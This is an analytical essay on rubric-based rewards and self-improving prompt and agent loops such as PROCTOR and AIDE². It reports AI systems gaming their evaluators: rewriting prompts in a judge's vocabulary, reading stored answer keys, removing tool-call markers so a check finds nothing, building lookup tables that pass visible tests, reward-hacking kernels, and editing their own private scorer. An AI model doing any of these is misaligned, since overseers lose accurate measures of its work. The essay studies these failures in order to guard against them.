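Hiding half of a rubric's criteria at random works less well when some criteria are duplicates. One medical rubric on nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children, has three criteria about the injury becoming rarer after age five, and at least one of them stays visible about seven times in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding each group together. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from the model that was run more than once and compares only the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, grouping did 1.1 points worse.

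Hiding criteria makes errors in judging the existing ones harder to exploit, but it doesn't add missing criteria. If no criterion covers location, an answer that puts Paris in Asia still loses no points.

### Adding criteria over time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, ICML 2026) also varies the reward, but in a planned order. A model first learns to write short stories by one criterion, and a new criterion is added every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight and the older ones share the other half equally, so with five criteria the newest has a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/8.

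The judge is a frozen copy of the original model. It compares stories two at a time, and a story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other stories it beats:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} y_{i\succ j}$$

Here G is the number of stories, eight in the experiments, and y is 1 if the judge prefers story i to story j. Comparisons can still separate the stories once they all pass a yes-or-no test and would get equal ordinary scores. However, comparisons take a lot of computation. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons for each prompt.

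The method moves on from a criterion after 100 steps, an interval the researchers chose after training models on single criteria, such as plot coherence. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in several ways to separate the effect of changing the criteria from that of comparing in pairs. The first two columns show how often its stories beat the untrained model's on two writing benchmarks, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The last column shows the reported improvement on HealthBench.

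| Training reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing V3 | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | 61.1% | +8.3% |
| Fixed rubric with random dropout | 65.7% | 55.4% | Not reported |
| Fixed rubric, pairs | 69.6% | 68.2% | Not reported |
| Changing criteria, separate scores | 55.7% | 61.4% | +13.4% |
| Changing criteria, pairs | 73.9% | 69.3% | +14.6% |

For fiction, most of the gain came from comparing pairs of answers. On HealthBench, changing the criteria was more important, perhaps because medical criteria are concrete enough for a judge to score one answer at a time. The order of the criteria also seems to matter. With three random orders, the win rate ranged from 73.9% to 81.0% on FictionBench and from 51.4% to 72.1% on Creative Writing V3. These ranges are wider than the advantage of changing the criteria over using a fixed rubric with paired comparisons,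 so the benefit of changing the criteria is uncertain for fiction.

The dropout row is a second test of that idea, with a different task and judge. Dropout helped on one writing benchmark and hurt on the other.

### Tests that didn't use a rubric

A reference score based on a second rubric can have the same gaps as the original rubric, so the best evidence that a repair worked comes from people who compare whole answers. Motwani and colleagues hired three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. The annotators also rated six narrower qualities, which may have influenced their overall choice. Because the comparison was with the untrained model, it shows that the whole method improved the stories, but not how much the changing criteria contributed.

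To test RubricArmor, the researchers trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 ordinary user requests with different rubrics, then had GPT-4.1, instead of people, compare the resulting answers with a reference model's. On AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, Qwen2.5-3B won 15.6% of comparisons before training, 18.2% after training on one-attempt rubrics and 24.3% after training on RubricArmor's. The newer Qwen3-4B gained much less, with figures of 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. RubricArmor came first on every measure that corrected for length or style, which suggests that its models didn't win by padding their answers.

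Rubricon's results are weaker here. On the pairs where its rubrics gave clearly different scores, they agreed with human preferences 59.8% of the time, against 59.3% for a coding agent with no constraints on how it wrote rubrics. The two are tied, since the standard errors are 1.9 points. Tkachenko and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on HealthBench questions. The model scored 4.5% higher on physicians' rubrics when trained with Rubricon's rubrics than with the best competing ones. Both Rubricon and the competing method had received example answers by physicians when writing their HealthBench rubrics.

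Rubric Dropout did not include a test of this type. Its evaluation judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was stronger than the training judge and used different rubrics, but it still graded criterion by criterion.

Tests that don't use the rubric matter most in medicine, where a panel of models judging without the rubric preferred the original model to the rubric-trained one. The main medical results for Rubricon, Rubric Dropout and Rubric Curriculum RL are all rubric scores, so they don't show whether a reader would prefer the new answers.

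### Small criteria and moving standards

RubricArmor and Rubricon both require atomic criteria, each of which tests one thing. This helps because judges often give full credit when an answer meets only half of a compound criterion. But a judge that checks one criterion at a time can miss the quality of the whole answer. Rubricon's judge receives the answer and one criterion, without the original request. It can check whether a self-introduction has a clear structure, but it can't detect that the user asked for a rewrite and got advice unless a criterion covers this.

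Adding up verdicts on individual criteria can also lose information that an overall judgement would keep. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. A developer could combine the two approaches, using atomic criteria for facts and requirements and a separate comparison of whole answers for everything else. The comparison would be harder to turn into feedback for the generator, but it could penalise faults missing from the rubric.

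Changing the rubric also makes scores harder to compare, because different versions measure different things. If a repair adds a check that most answers fail, the average score drops even though the answers are no worse. Rubric Dropout avoids this by returning to the full rubric for every evaluation. Rubric Curriculum RL can't use its training reward to measure progress, because wins and losses balance in every group of eight stories. The average reward is therefore always one half, however good the stories become.

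Anyone who repairs a rubric during a project needs to keep some old answers and grade them again with the new version. The change in the old answers' scores shows how much stricter the rubric has become, and any remaining change in the latest scores comes from the new answers. The same precaution applies when a system replaces its whole scorer, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does.

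## Rewriting prompts against a model judge: the PROCTOR field report

A loop can also rewrite the judge's rubric automatically and keep the version that agrees best with reference ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an early prototype. A judge rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness, and a second model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings.

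One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a short placeholder in brackets. Without criteria, the judge returned prose with no ratings, and the error-handling code in the program that read its answers silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop promoted the empty rubric as its best version. Every component had worked as designed, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

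### Why a constant score can beat an informative one

The loop measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's rating and the reference rating. In this invented example, one judge rates every codebase one point too high, and the other gives every codebase a 3.

| Codebase | Reference rating | Generous judge | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
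| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The generous judge ranks the codebases correctly, and subtracting one point from each of its ratings would make them all match the reference. The constant score doesn't distinguish the best codebase from the worst, but it has less than half the generous judge's error because most of the reference ratings are in the middle of the scale. It also matches the reference exactly three times out of five, while the generous judge never does.

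Correlation would reveal the difference, since it is perfect for the generous judge and undefined for a judge whose rating never varies. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) evaluates judges by correlation and signed bias as well as mean absolute error. Signed bias is the average of the judge's rating minus the human one. The generous judge's signed bias is +1.0, so a developer can correct its ratings by subtracting 1.0.

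Raw agreement can also overstate how well real judges perform. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 21 judges compared chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. Correcting for chance matches lowered their agreement with the reference verdicts by 34 to 41 percentage points.

A simpler safeguard would have been enough in Wahi's prototype. If the program had counted each missing rating as the largest possible error, the empty rubric would have ranked last.

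### Four places where the measurement failed

Wahi ran prompt-rewriting loops in production for several months in 2026. Most rewrote the prompt of an agent that did the work itself, such as checking contract clauses against a company's policies. Nine of the ten test suites came from legal and commercial document review, and the tenth was the code benchmark. Wahi recorded eleven kinds of failure and grouped them by whether the fault lay in the judge, the system around it, the reference labels or the optimizer's response to the score.

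The judge scored tidy-looking code too leniently. One backend service repeatedly allocated memory without releasing it, which would crash the service under sustained load. The judge praised its conventional style and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. In another codebase, the judge detected code that silently discarded every error, but described it approvingly as defensive. Telling the judge to pay more attention wouldn't have helped, because it had already detected the fault and counted it as a strength.

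The machinery failed in the placeholder case, and it could also err in the opposite direction. One rewrite made an agent return its findings as a list instead of the structure the scoring program expected. The findings were correct, but the program crashed on the new format. A crash like this could give a sound change a pass rate of zero.

A wrong reference label did more lasting damage. A program that turned reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever it failed to find a particular piece of text. It gave this label to an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a mistake. To fix the supposed mistake, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, even though they were correct and the agent needed them for other contracts. In a one-off evaluation,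 the bad label would have affected the result for only one case.

More rounds wouldn't have corrected this, because a self-improving loop keeps the errors its verifier can't detect (*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, 2026).

The optimizer also found weaknesses on its own. In the compliance suites, a judge compared the agent's reasons with those of a human reviewer. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that the agent's explanations used vocabulary that the judge was more likely to accept. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding defects.

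Other prompt optimizers produce similar results. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) had two optimizers rewrite 148 prompts that contained checkable instructions. A separate judge then looked for rewrites that gamed the checks, for example by changing "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". It flagged 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, an established optimizer, and 37% of those from their own method. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so the absolute rates are probably too high. The optimizers' success rates, 84.5% and 82.4%, were too close to reveal the difference in gaming.

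In Wahi's early runs, some agents could also access stored reference answers. They scored 100% on all six affected suites, but between 35.3% and 88.9% after Wahi blocked that access. A mistake in how one contract case was written exposed the problem. The case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do, and the agents had passed it.

PROCTOR, the architecture Wahi developed in response to these failures, deliberately plants such impossible cases, and a perfect score triggers an audit. In a later paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) cautions that passing an impossible case is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating, since an ambiguous case or an unrelated bug could also produce a pass. Impossible cases should also stay out of the main quality score, or the loop would optimize for wrong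 answers.

PROCTOR also runs the agents under test without tools, and four cases timed out because the prompt ordered the agent to read a file it could no longer open. A note cancelling the order fixed two of the cases when placed below it, and a more emphatic version placed above it fixed all four. A loop that only appends new rules may therefore add corrections that the agent doesn't follow.

### Six versions of the judge's instructions

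Wahi first tried to improve the judge. The table shows six versions of the code judge's instructions and how well its ratings under each version matched the reference ratings for 54 directories.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
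| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar leak in frontend code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

The sixth version changed only the order of the output. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a score at the start can't take account of the reasons that follow it. The model may then produce reasons to fit the score.

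Between rounds 5 and 6, the order changed but the rubric's wording did not, and the results improved by five directories. But round 5 had the worst results of the six rounds. The whole effort gained three directories out of 54 compared with the original rubric.

Older experiments also favour putting the reasons first. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), models that analysed a dialogue before rating it did better on 85% of the measures than models that gave the rating first. But the order can also raise or lower scores overall. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), a 2023 version of GPT-4 gave dialogues an average of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first. An overall shift can reduce the mean error by itself, as the constant score did. Wahi reports no correlations, so it's unclear whether the code judge became better at telling good code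 from bad.

The benefit may also depend on the model and the task. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that gave verdicts without written reasons. Most did worse on easier comparisons, but a few of the strongest models did as well or slightly better on difficult ones.

Wahi acknowledges in the later paper that four unsuccessful rewrites don't show that a rubric's wording is unimportant. On RubricBench, for example, a judge did far better with human-written rubrics than with its own. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used an optimizer to rewrite a judge's rubric, drawing on agent runs with known outcomes. With the new rubric, the judge wrongly passed 11.5% of failed runs, compared with 17.3% for a judge with a generic rubric. The difference is three runs, and overall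 agreement didn't improve significantly.

### Separating the power to propose, judge and apply

Rewriting the rubric had achieved so little that Wahi limited what a judge's approval could do. PROCTOR divides the work of changing a prompt among four roles.

| Role | What it works from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | The current prompt and the failed training cases | Diagnoses the cause, but may not write prompt text |
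| Optimizer | The critic's diagnosis | Drafts a patch, but can't test or apply it |
| Teacher | The patch and the failures it should fix | Grades the patch against a rubric, but can't rewrite it |
| Orchestrator | The files, test results and records of the run | Runs the tests and applies approved patches |

The critic, optimizer and teacher have no tools, and each starts every iteration with no memory of earlier ones. The teacher needn't be a stronger model than the optimizer, but it has different powers. Its rubric covers whether a patch will generalize, whether it preserves the prompt's structure, whether it is concise, and whether the agent can carry out its instructions.

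The orchestrator keeps a patch only if

$$M(p) \wedge T(p) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

Here S is the current prompt, p is the patch, and S ⊕ p is the prompt with the patch applied. M is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, and T is 1 if the teacher approves it. R is the measured pass rate on the training cases.

Suppose a contract agent passes 60 of 81 training cases, and the optimizer drafts a patch to fix some of the failures. Mechanical checks run first and reject the patch if it adds more than one example or edits more than two instructions, although the critic can raise the instruction limit to five for a major restructuring. They also reject text that tells the agent to open files, browse or run commands, and any change that breaks the prompt or alters its specified output format.

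If the patch passes, the teacher reads it. If the teacher also approves, the orchestrator applies the patch and runs all 81 cases again. The patch stays if at least 60 cases pass. Otherwise, the critic diagnoses what went wrong and the optimizer tries again. After three unsuccessful attempts, the orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

The pass rate only has to stay level, so a patch that fixes two cases and breaks two others is kept. Rerunning an unchanged suite can also change the number of passing cases by one, so a slightly harmful patch can be accepted by luck.

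### Why the teacher can't overrule a mechanical check

Under this rule, the teacher can reject a patch that passed every mechanical check, but it can't overrule a failed check. Wahi's reason is that the teacher reads text written to persuade it. A convincing explanation could lead it to excuse a fault, much as the tester in Anthropic's software-building system at first excused bugs it had found. A fixed rule gives the same result however well the patch reads. It also tests for faults that good wording can't offset, such as a broken output format that prevents the next program from reading the agent's answers.

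Mechanical checks can also use evidence that a judge overlooks. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) reports a case in which two leading judges gave a plausible answer at least 0.85 out of 1, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. A program that checked the record of the agent's actions scored the answer 0.

The order of the checks also saves money. In the one run for which Wahi kept full accounts, the critic, optimizer and teacher used about 15,000 tokens, while testing used about 45 million. Rejecting a bad patch before testing therefore saves nearly all the tokens it would have used.

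Passing a mechanical check proves much less than failing one. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), an agent built on GPT-OSS-120B interpreted 83.0% of customers' orders correctly without an enforced output format and 81.3% with one, a difference that chance could explain. The format guaranteed that a quantity was a whole number, but not that it was the number the customer had asked for.

Limiting edits doesn't limit their effect either, because one short instruction can change an agent's behaviour on every task. Wahi illustrates this with an invented system that has five possible outputs and a scorer that greatly overrates the most common one. Even a tightly limited adjustment raises the proxy score from 0.75 to 0.87 while true quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04. When the scorer instead overrates two rare outputs, the same limit prevents most of the harm.

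Some decisions still need the teacher. Suppose a patch adds a twelve-month limit on contract terms. The limit might come from a published standard, or the optimizer might have inferred it from three failed cases that happened to exceed twelve months. The wording could be identical either way, so a mechanical check can't distinguish a real policy from a rule overfitted to the test cases.

PROCTOR also detects memorization by testing on hidden cases that the critic, optimizer and teacher never see. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalization, though the gain on the hidden cases amounts to only two cases.

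### Failures that the acceptance rule still allows

PROCTOR should prevent the failures caused by the machinery or by access to stored answers. Its format check is meant to catch prompts that no longer produce readable output, and its agent has no tools to search for an answer key.

The rule gives less protection against the other failures. Copying the judge's vocabulary passed every mechanical check and raised the measured pass rate. Deleting the tax rules improved agreement with the labels. In both cases, only the teacher could have rejected the patch. Hidden cases wouldn't necessarily help. Wahi points out that new cases can reveal memorized answers, but not a shortcut that works on the judge in every case.

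Wahi wants to demote the judge "from oracle to advisor", but PROCTOR achieves this only partly. In the two largest contract suites, a language model grades each answer as pass or fail, so the pass rate that controls acceptance still depends on a model judge.

Wahi also found no mechanical remedy for some of the judge's biases. In one case, an agent correctly reported an illegal three-year contract term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed the agent for not reporting a stray semicolon. In another, a judge rejected a correct explanation because it lacked the expected phrase.

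The teacher made mistakes too. Over about fifty iterations, PROCTOR logged 13 rejections or reversals, and in six of them the teacher had approved a patch that lowered the pass rate in testing. One such patch cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The teacher grades a patch's text, which doesn't show how the agent will behave.

Retries may make the teacher's approval less reliable. The optimizer retains the teacher's objections across its three attempts, so a patch approved on the third may be better, or it may only be tailored to the teacher. The essay experiment showed a similar pattern, with scores drifting upwards as the writer and judge exchanged drafts and comments.

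The log of 13 interventions also makes the safeguards look more effective than they were. Two were rejections for too many examples, which happened because the optimizer's instructions allowed three while the mechanical check allowed only one. Another is the placeholder case, but Wahi credits a human audit with catching it. Three of the remaining entries were patches that told the agent to read files or run commands, and one was an impossible case that an agent had passed.

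### How much the field report can establish

The incidents in Wahi's report are more persuasive than its totals, because most of them have an identifiable cause. They show that these failures can happen in working systems, but not how often, because Wahi recorded them while doing other work and didn't search for them systematically.

All the evidence comes from one author's internal systems, which other researchers can't inspect, and from a single family of models. The suites range from 9 to 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. Each pass rate comes from one run. No experiment compared PROCTOR with a loop that lacked its safeguards, so their combined effect on the final prompts is unknown.

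Another weakness of the code benchmark is that senior engineers rated only 15 of its 54 directories. A model labelled the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average. For most of the benchmark, the six rounds therefore measured how well one model agreed with another.

One recorded failure was a judge that Wahi tuned on 15 directories. It matched 80% of the ratings there but only 51.9% on the full set, a drop Wahi attributes to overfitting. If those were the 15 directories that the engineers rated, as seems likely, the judge matched 12 of the 15 human ratings and 16 of the 39 model-made ones. Some of the drop could then come from the change from human to model-made ratings.

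Google recommends a similar separation of roles in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026). In the tool it describes, whatever proposes a change never grades it, and the developer makes the final decision on each change. Melnyk and Dai treat the judges' scores as a guide to direction and trust the difference between runs more than any single score.

In the vendor's demonstration, which used simulated conversations, a travel-planning agent ignored changes that users made partway through a conversation in 21% of cases. Adding three sentences to its prompt reduced this to 5%. A general score would have partly hidden the fault, because one conversation in which the agent ignored the user's change still earned 0.80 for meeting four of five criteria.

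Human approval would also have helped with two of Wahi's failures. A developer who read each patch would have seen that the placeholder had replaced the rubric, and might have asked why the optimizer proposed deleting the tax rules.

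## An agent that rewrites its own code against hidden grades: AIDE²

PROCTOR rewrites an agent's prompt, and a model judge grades much of the result. Other loops rewrite the agent's whole program and can replace the rubric with a test that runs the candidate's work and returns a number. Because polished wording can't raise that number, these loops have less need for the mechanical checks that PROCTOR places around its judge, though flaws in the test can still inflate the score.

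A judge can grade an essay by reading it once, but grading an agent requires an inner loop in which the agent works through a set of tasks and the system measures what it produces. Each grade therefore takes a lot of computation, and it varies from run to run because the agent works differently each time.

Two systems from 2025 led up to this design. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a database of programs, has language models modify them, and scores the new versions by running them. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the models it is built on, but it improves programs for a given problem, not itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine does edit itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 rounds of self-editing raised its score on a set of software-repair tasks from 20%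 to 50%, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model long since surpassed. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for stopping the model from pretending to use tools. Their check added special markers to every real tool call and searched the model's own text for them, since a marker there meant that the model had faked a call. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers, so the check found nothing. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they saw such gaming more often when they didn't hide it.

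### What visible tests leave out

Tests can have gaps, just as rubrics can. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured these gaps on 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system. The agents could run visible tests, each checking one feature. Hidden tests then checked whether those features worked in combination, as the task description required. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

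One task was to build a C compiler. The search first produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that recognised each visible test program and returned a stored answer. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because only the visible score counted.

Such blatant tricks were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program handled every type of query in the visible tests but passed only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined those types. Adding combined queries to the visible tests cut the difference between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9, but a similar change on the compiler task widened it by 25.

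A large test suite can also omit a whole type of requirement. Zhao and colleagues examined another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed an established suite of over 900 programs but accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The suite contained only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

### Two loops and two sets of scores

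AIDE² combines executed tests with hidden grades. Weco AI, which develops research agents, published it in September 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner loop in which an agent does research tasks and an outer loop that rewrites that agent.

In the inner loop, the agent receives working code and a measure to improve, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model. It edits the code, runs it, reads a public score and tries again until it has spent a fixed sum on model calls and computing. It then hands in one solution of its choice. The system scores this solution on private data that the agent never sees, and averages the results to get the agent's grade:

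$$\text{grade} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T}{T}$$

T is the number of tasks, and each s is the private score of the agent's solution to one task. The agent attempts each task several times, and the system averages those scores too. The tasks cover machine learning, contest problems that call for clever approximations, and improving other agents' prompts and workflows.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The system runs the rewrite on all the tasks and keeps it only if its grade is higher. Grading costs far more than proposing, so the agents under test used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper Google model, while the outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7.

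Suppose the current agent averages 0.80 on public data and 0.74 on private data. One rewrite tunes its solutions more closely to the public data and gets 0.86 on public data and 0.72 on private data. Another gets 0.82 and 0.76. A rule based on public scores would keep the first, but AIDE² keeps the second. In three actual runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current agent on public scores.

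The fixed budget also rules out gains that come only from spending more. An agent that simply makes more model calls would probably find better solutions, but here it would run out of money, so a rewrite has to use the same budget more effectively.

### Seven accepted rewrites in eight days

The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, exceeding the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

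Srikanth and colleagues treat the repeated acceptances as evidence of a sustained trend, but luck alone would produce several. Suppose every rewrite were exactly as good as the original and grades differed only by chance. The second grade would have a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of acceptances would be

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

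The two further runs did no better than chance, but the main run did, mostly because of its later rewrites. Five of its seven acceptances came after the first 20 proposals, when chance would produce only about 1.5. Both chance figures are slightly too high because some proposals had bugs and were never graded.

Chance also inflates the winning grade. If it typically moved each grade by 0.01 in either direction, the best of 100 equally good agents would appear about 0.025 better than it was. Chance could explain the whole rise of 0.075 only if it typically moved each grade by about 0.03. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so chance may account for a good part of the rise, though probably not all.

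A lucky acceptance also affects later rounds, because AIDE² builds each rewrite on the current best agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less vulnerable because it keeps every agent that can still edit code, and any of them can become the parent of a new version. Two ancestors of its best agent scored below their own parents, and AIDE²'s rule would have discarded both. Ren and colleagues describe a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform.

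The Darwin Gödel Machine also reduces noise by testing promising agents more thoroughly. Every agent attempts 10 software-repair tasks, those that pass attempt 50 more, and the best attempt 200 in total. AIDE² could similarly grade a narrow winner again before accepting it, though this would take more compute.

### How a hidden grade wears out

A hidden grade helps because an agent can't tailor its solutions to data it has never seen. The lookup-table compiler would have scored zero on the hidden tests, and a search that selected on those tests would have kept the genuine compiler. But the protection weakens each time the loop uses the grade to make a decision. In AIDE², the inner agent never sees the private grades, but the outer loop selects for them, so they become the outer loop's proxy score.

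With enough attempts, an agent can learn hidden answers from scores alone. Suppose it submits answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, changes one, and submits again. Whether the score rises or falls shows which answer to that question is right. Repeating this for each question would reveal the whole answer key in about a hundred submissions.

In an experiment reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, limits on submissions did little to prevent this kind of abuse. The researchers removed all labels from the research agents' workspace, and the agents sent their predictions to a remote service that returned only a score. Unlimited submissions made reward hacking worse, and limits suppressed it only when they were extremely tight, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

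AIDE²'s outer loop reveals much less, because it had only 99 proposals and each grade was an average over many tasks. But the outer agent can also examine the evaluation records, which contain more than a single number.

Keeping the grades hidden also requires keeping the agent away from the scorer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI agents involved in a July 2026 security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

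AIDE² changed how one of its own tasks was scored. The task's private scoring script had a bug that made every test case fail if any one of them did. The final agent includes a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it could have exploited it, and the repair seems legitimate.

Still, an agent whose code can change the outcome of private scoring has too much access. *Infinity Machine* avoids this by putting its grading program off limits. The patch may also have raised the final agent's grade without improving its research. If Weco's production agent had to use the unpatched script, some of the difference between 0.778 and 0.749 could come from the patch.

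### Results on four outside benchmarks

The best protection against an overfitted grade is a test that never influenced selection. Srikanth and colleagues ran four such tests on the starting agent, two later versions and the production agent. The table gives each score with its standard error, and higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 (final) | Production agent |
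|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest problems) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

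The final version beat the starting agent on all four, which is much better evidence of real improvement than the rise in its grade. The comparison with the production agent is less impressive, since the differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are within the margin of error. The final version clearly won on ALE-Bench, but the production agent was easy to beat there because it did no better than the stripped-down starting agent.

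The weather result is the most interesting because the loop had never selected agents on anything similar. The agents had to improve the physics code of a forecasting model. Both later versions found the same family of changes in all three attempts, while the starting and production agents each found something comparable at most once. But we can't tell from a single task how often the new agents would do well in unfamiliar fields.

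Most of the improvement on these tests came in the first half of the run. Between versions 47 and 85, only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose. All four tests used agents from the run with seven acceptances, so they don't show whether the other two runs produced equally good agents.

A better agent design may matter less when the model is stronger. On MLE-Bench, the new design gave Claude Fable 5 no clear advantage. On ALE-Bench, however, with $20 for each attempt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final agent, while the much stronger Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting agent. The ALE-Bench results may exaggerate the benefit of the redesign, because 48 of the starting agent's runs in these $20 tests ended early when its prompts outgrew the model's context window.

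### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so almost everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final agent divides its solutions among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It favours strategies that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. Every fifth step, it continues its best solution under a different strategy, which can get it out of a dead end while keeping the progress it has made.

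The final agent also uses shorter prompts. The starting agent included the full history of earlier attempts in every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent instead includes a short summary, plus recurring error messages when at least 15% of its solutions have had bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, depending on the benchmark. When cost limits the run, shorter prompts leave more of the budget for further attempts.

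Tam and colleagues, who work outside Weco, tested memory designs one at a time and also found that the design matters. Keeping a separate digest of every earlier attempt improved results by 8.6% on average over dropping the oldest attempts, while merging old attempts into one running summary improved them by only 0.3%. AIDE²'s summary concentrates on recent attempts, so a version that kept a digest of every attempt might do better.

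Some of the new code does nothing useful. For example, one added rule penalises solutions with suspiciously high scores, to avoid picking one that scored well by luck, but it never changed the agent's choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the outside tests. Because the loop accepts or rejects a rewrite as a whole, useless parts can survive alongside useful ones. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know which parts of the final agent produce its gains, and that its complexity could make it harder to use in a product.

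### Less reward hacking, by one measure

The researchers also tested whether the new agents were more likely to exploit visible scores. The agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics processor. They worked on each kernel in isolation, and the researchers then used the resulting kernels to train complete models. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but either kept less than half of that speedup in training or crashed there.

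| Agent | Reward hacking rate | Approximate cases out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Version 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Version 85 (final) | 32% | 12 |
| Production agent | 39% | 15 |

The final agent's advantage over the production agent is only about three cases, which could easily be chance. The fall from 55% to 32% is more convincing, though several cases can involve the same kernel, so they aren't fully independent. An agent that speeds up fewer kernels in isolation also has fewer chances to count as hacking, so a lower hacking rate doesn't by itself mean better kernels.

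Srikanth and colleagues call the fall an emergent behaviour because the loop never measured reward hacking directly. I find it less surprising than that term suggests, because the private grade penalises solutions that do well only on public data, a fault closely related to the one the kernel test measures. The final agent's prompts also include a reminder that private data will decide the score and an instruction to prefer robust solutions. Either could explain the change, but the researchers didn't test the rewrites separately.

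### Visible gains without real ones

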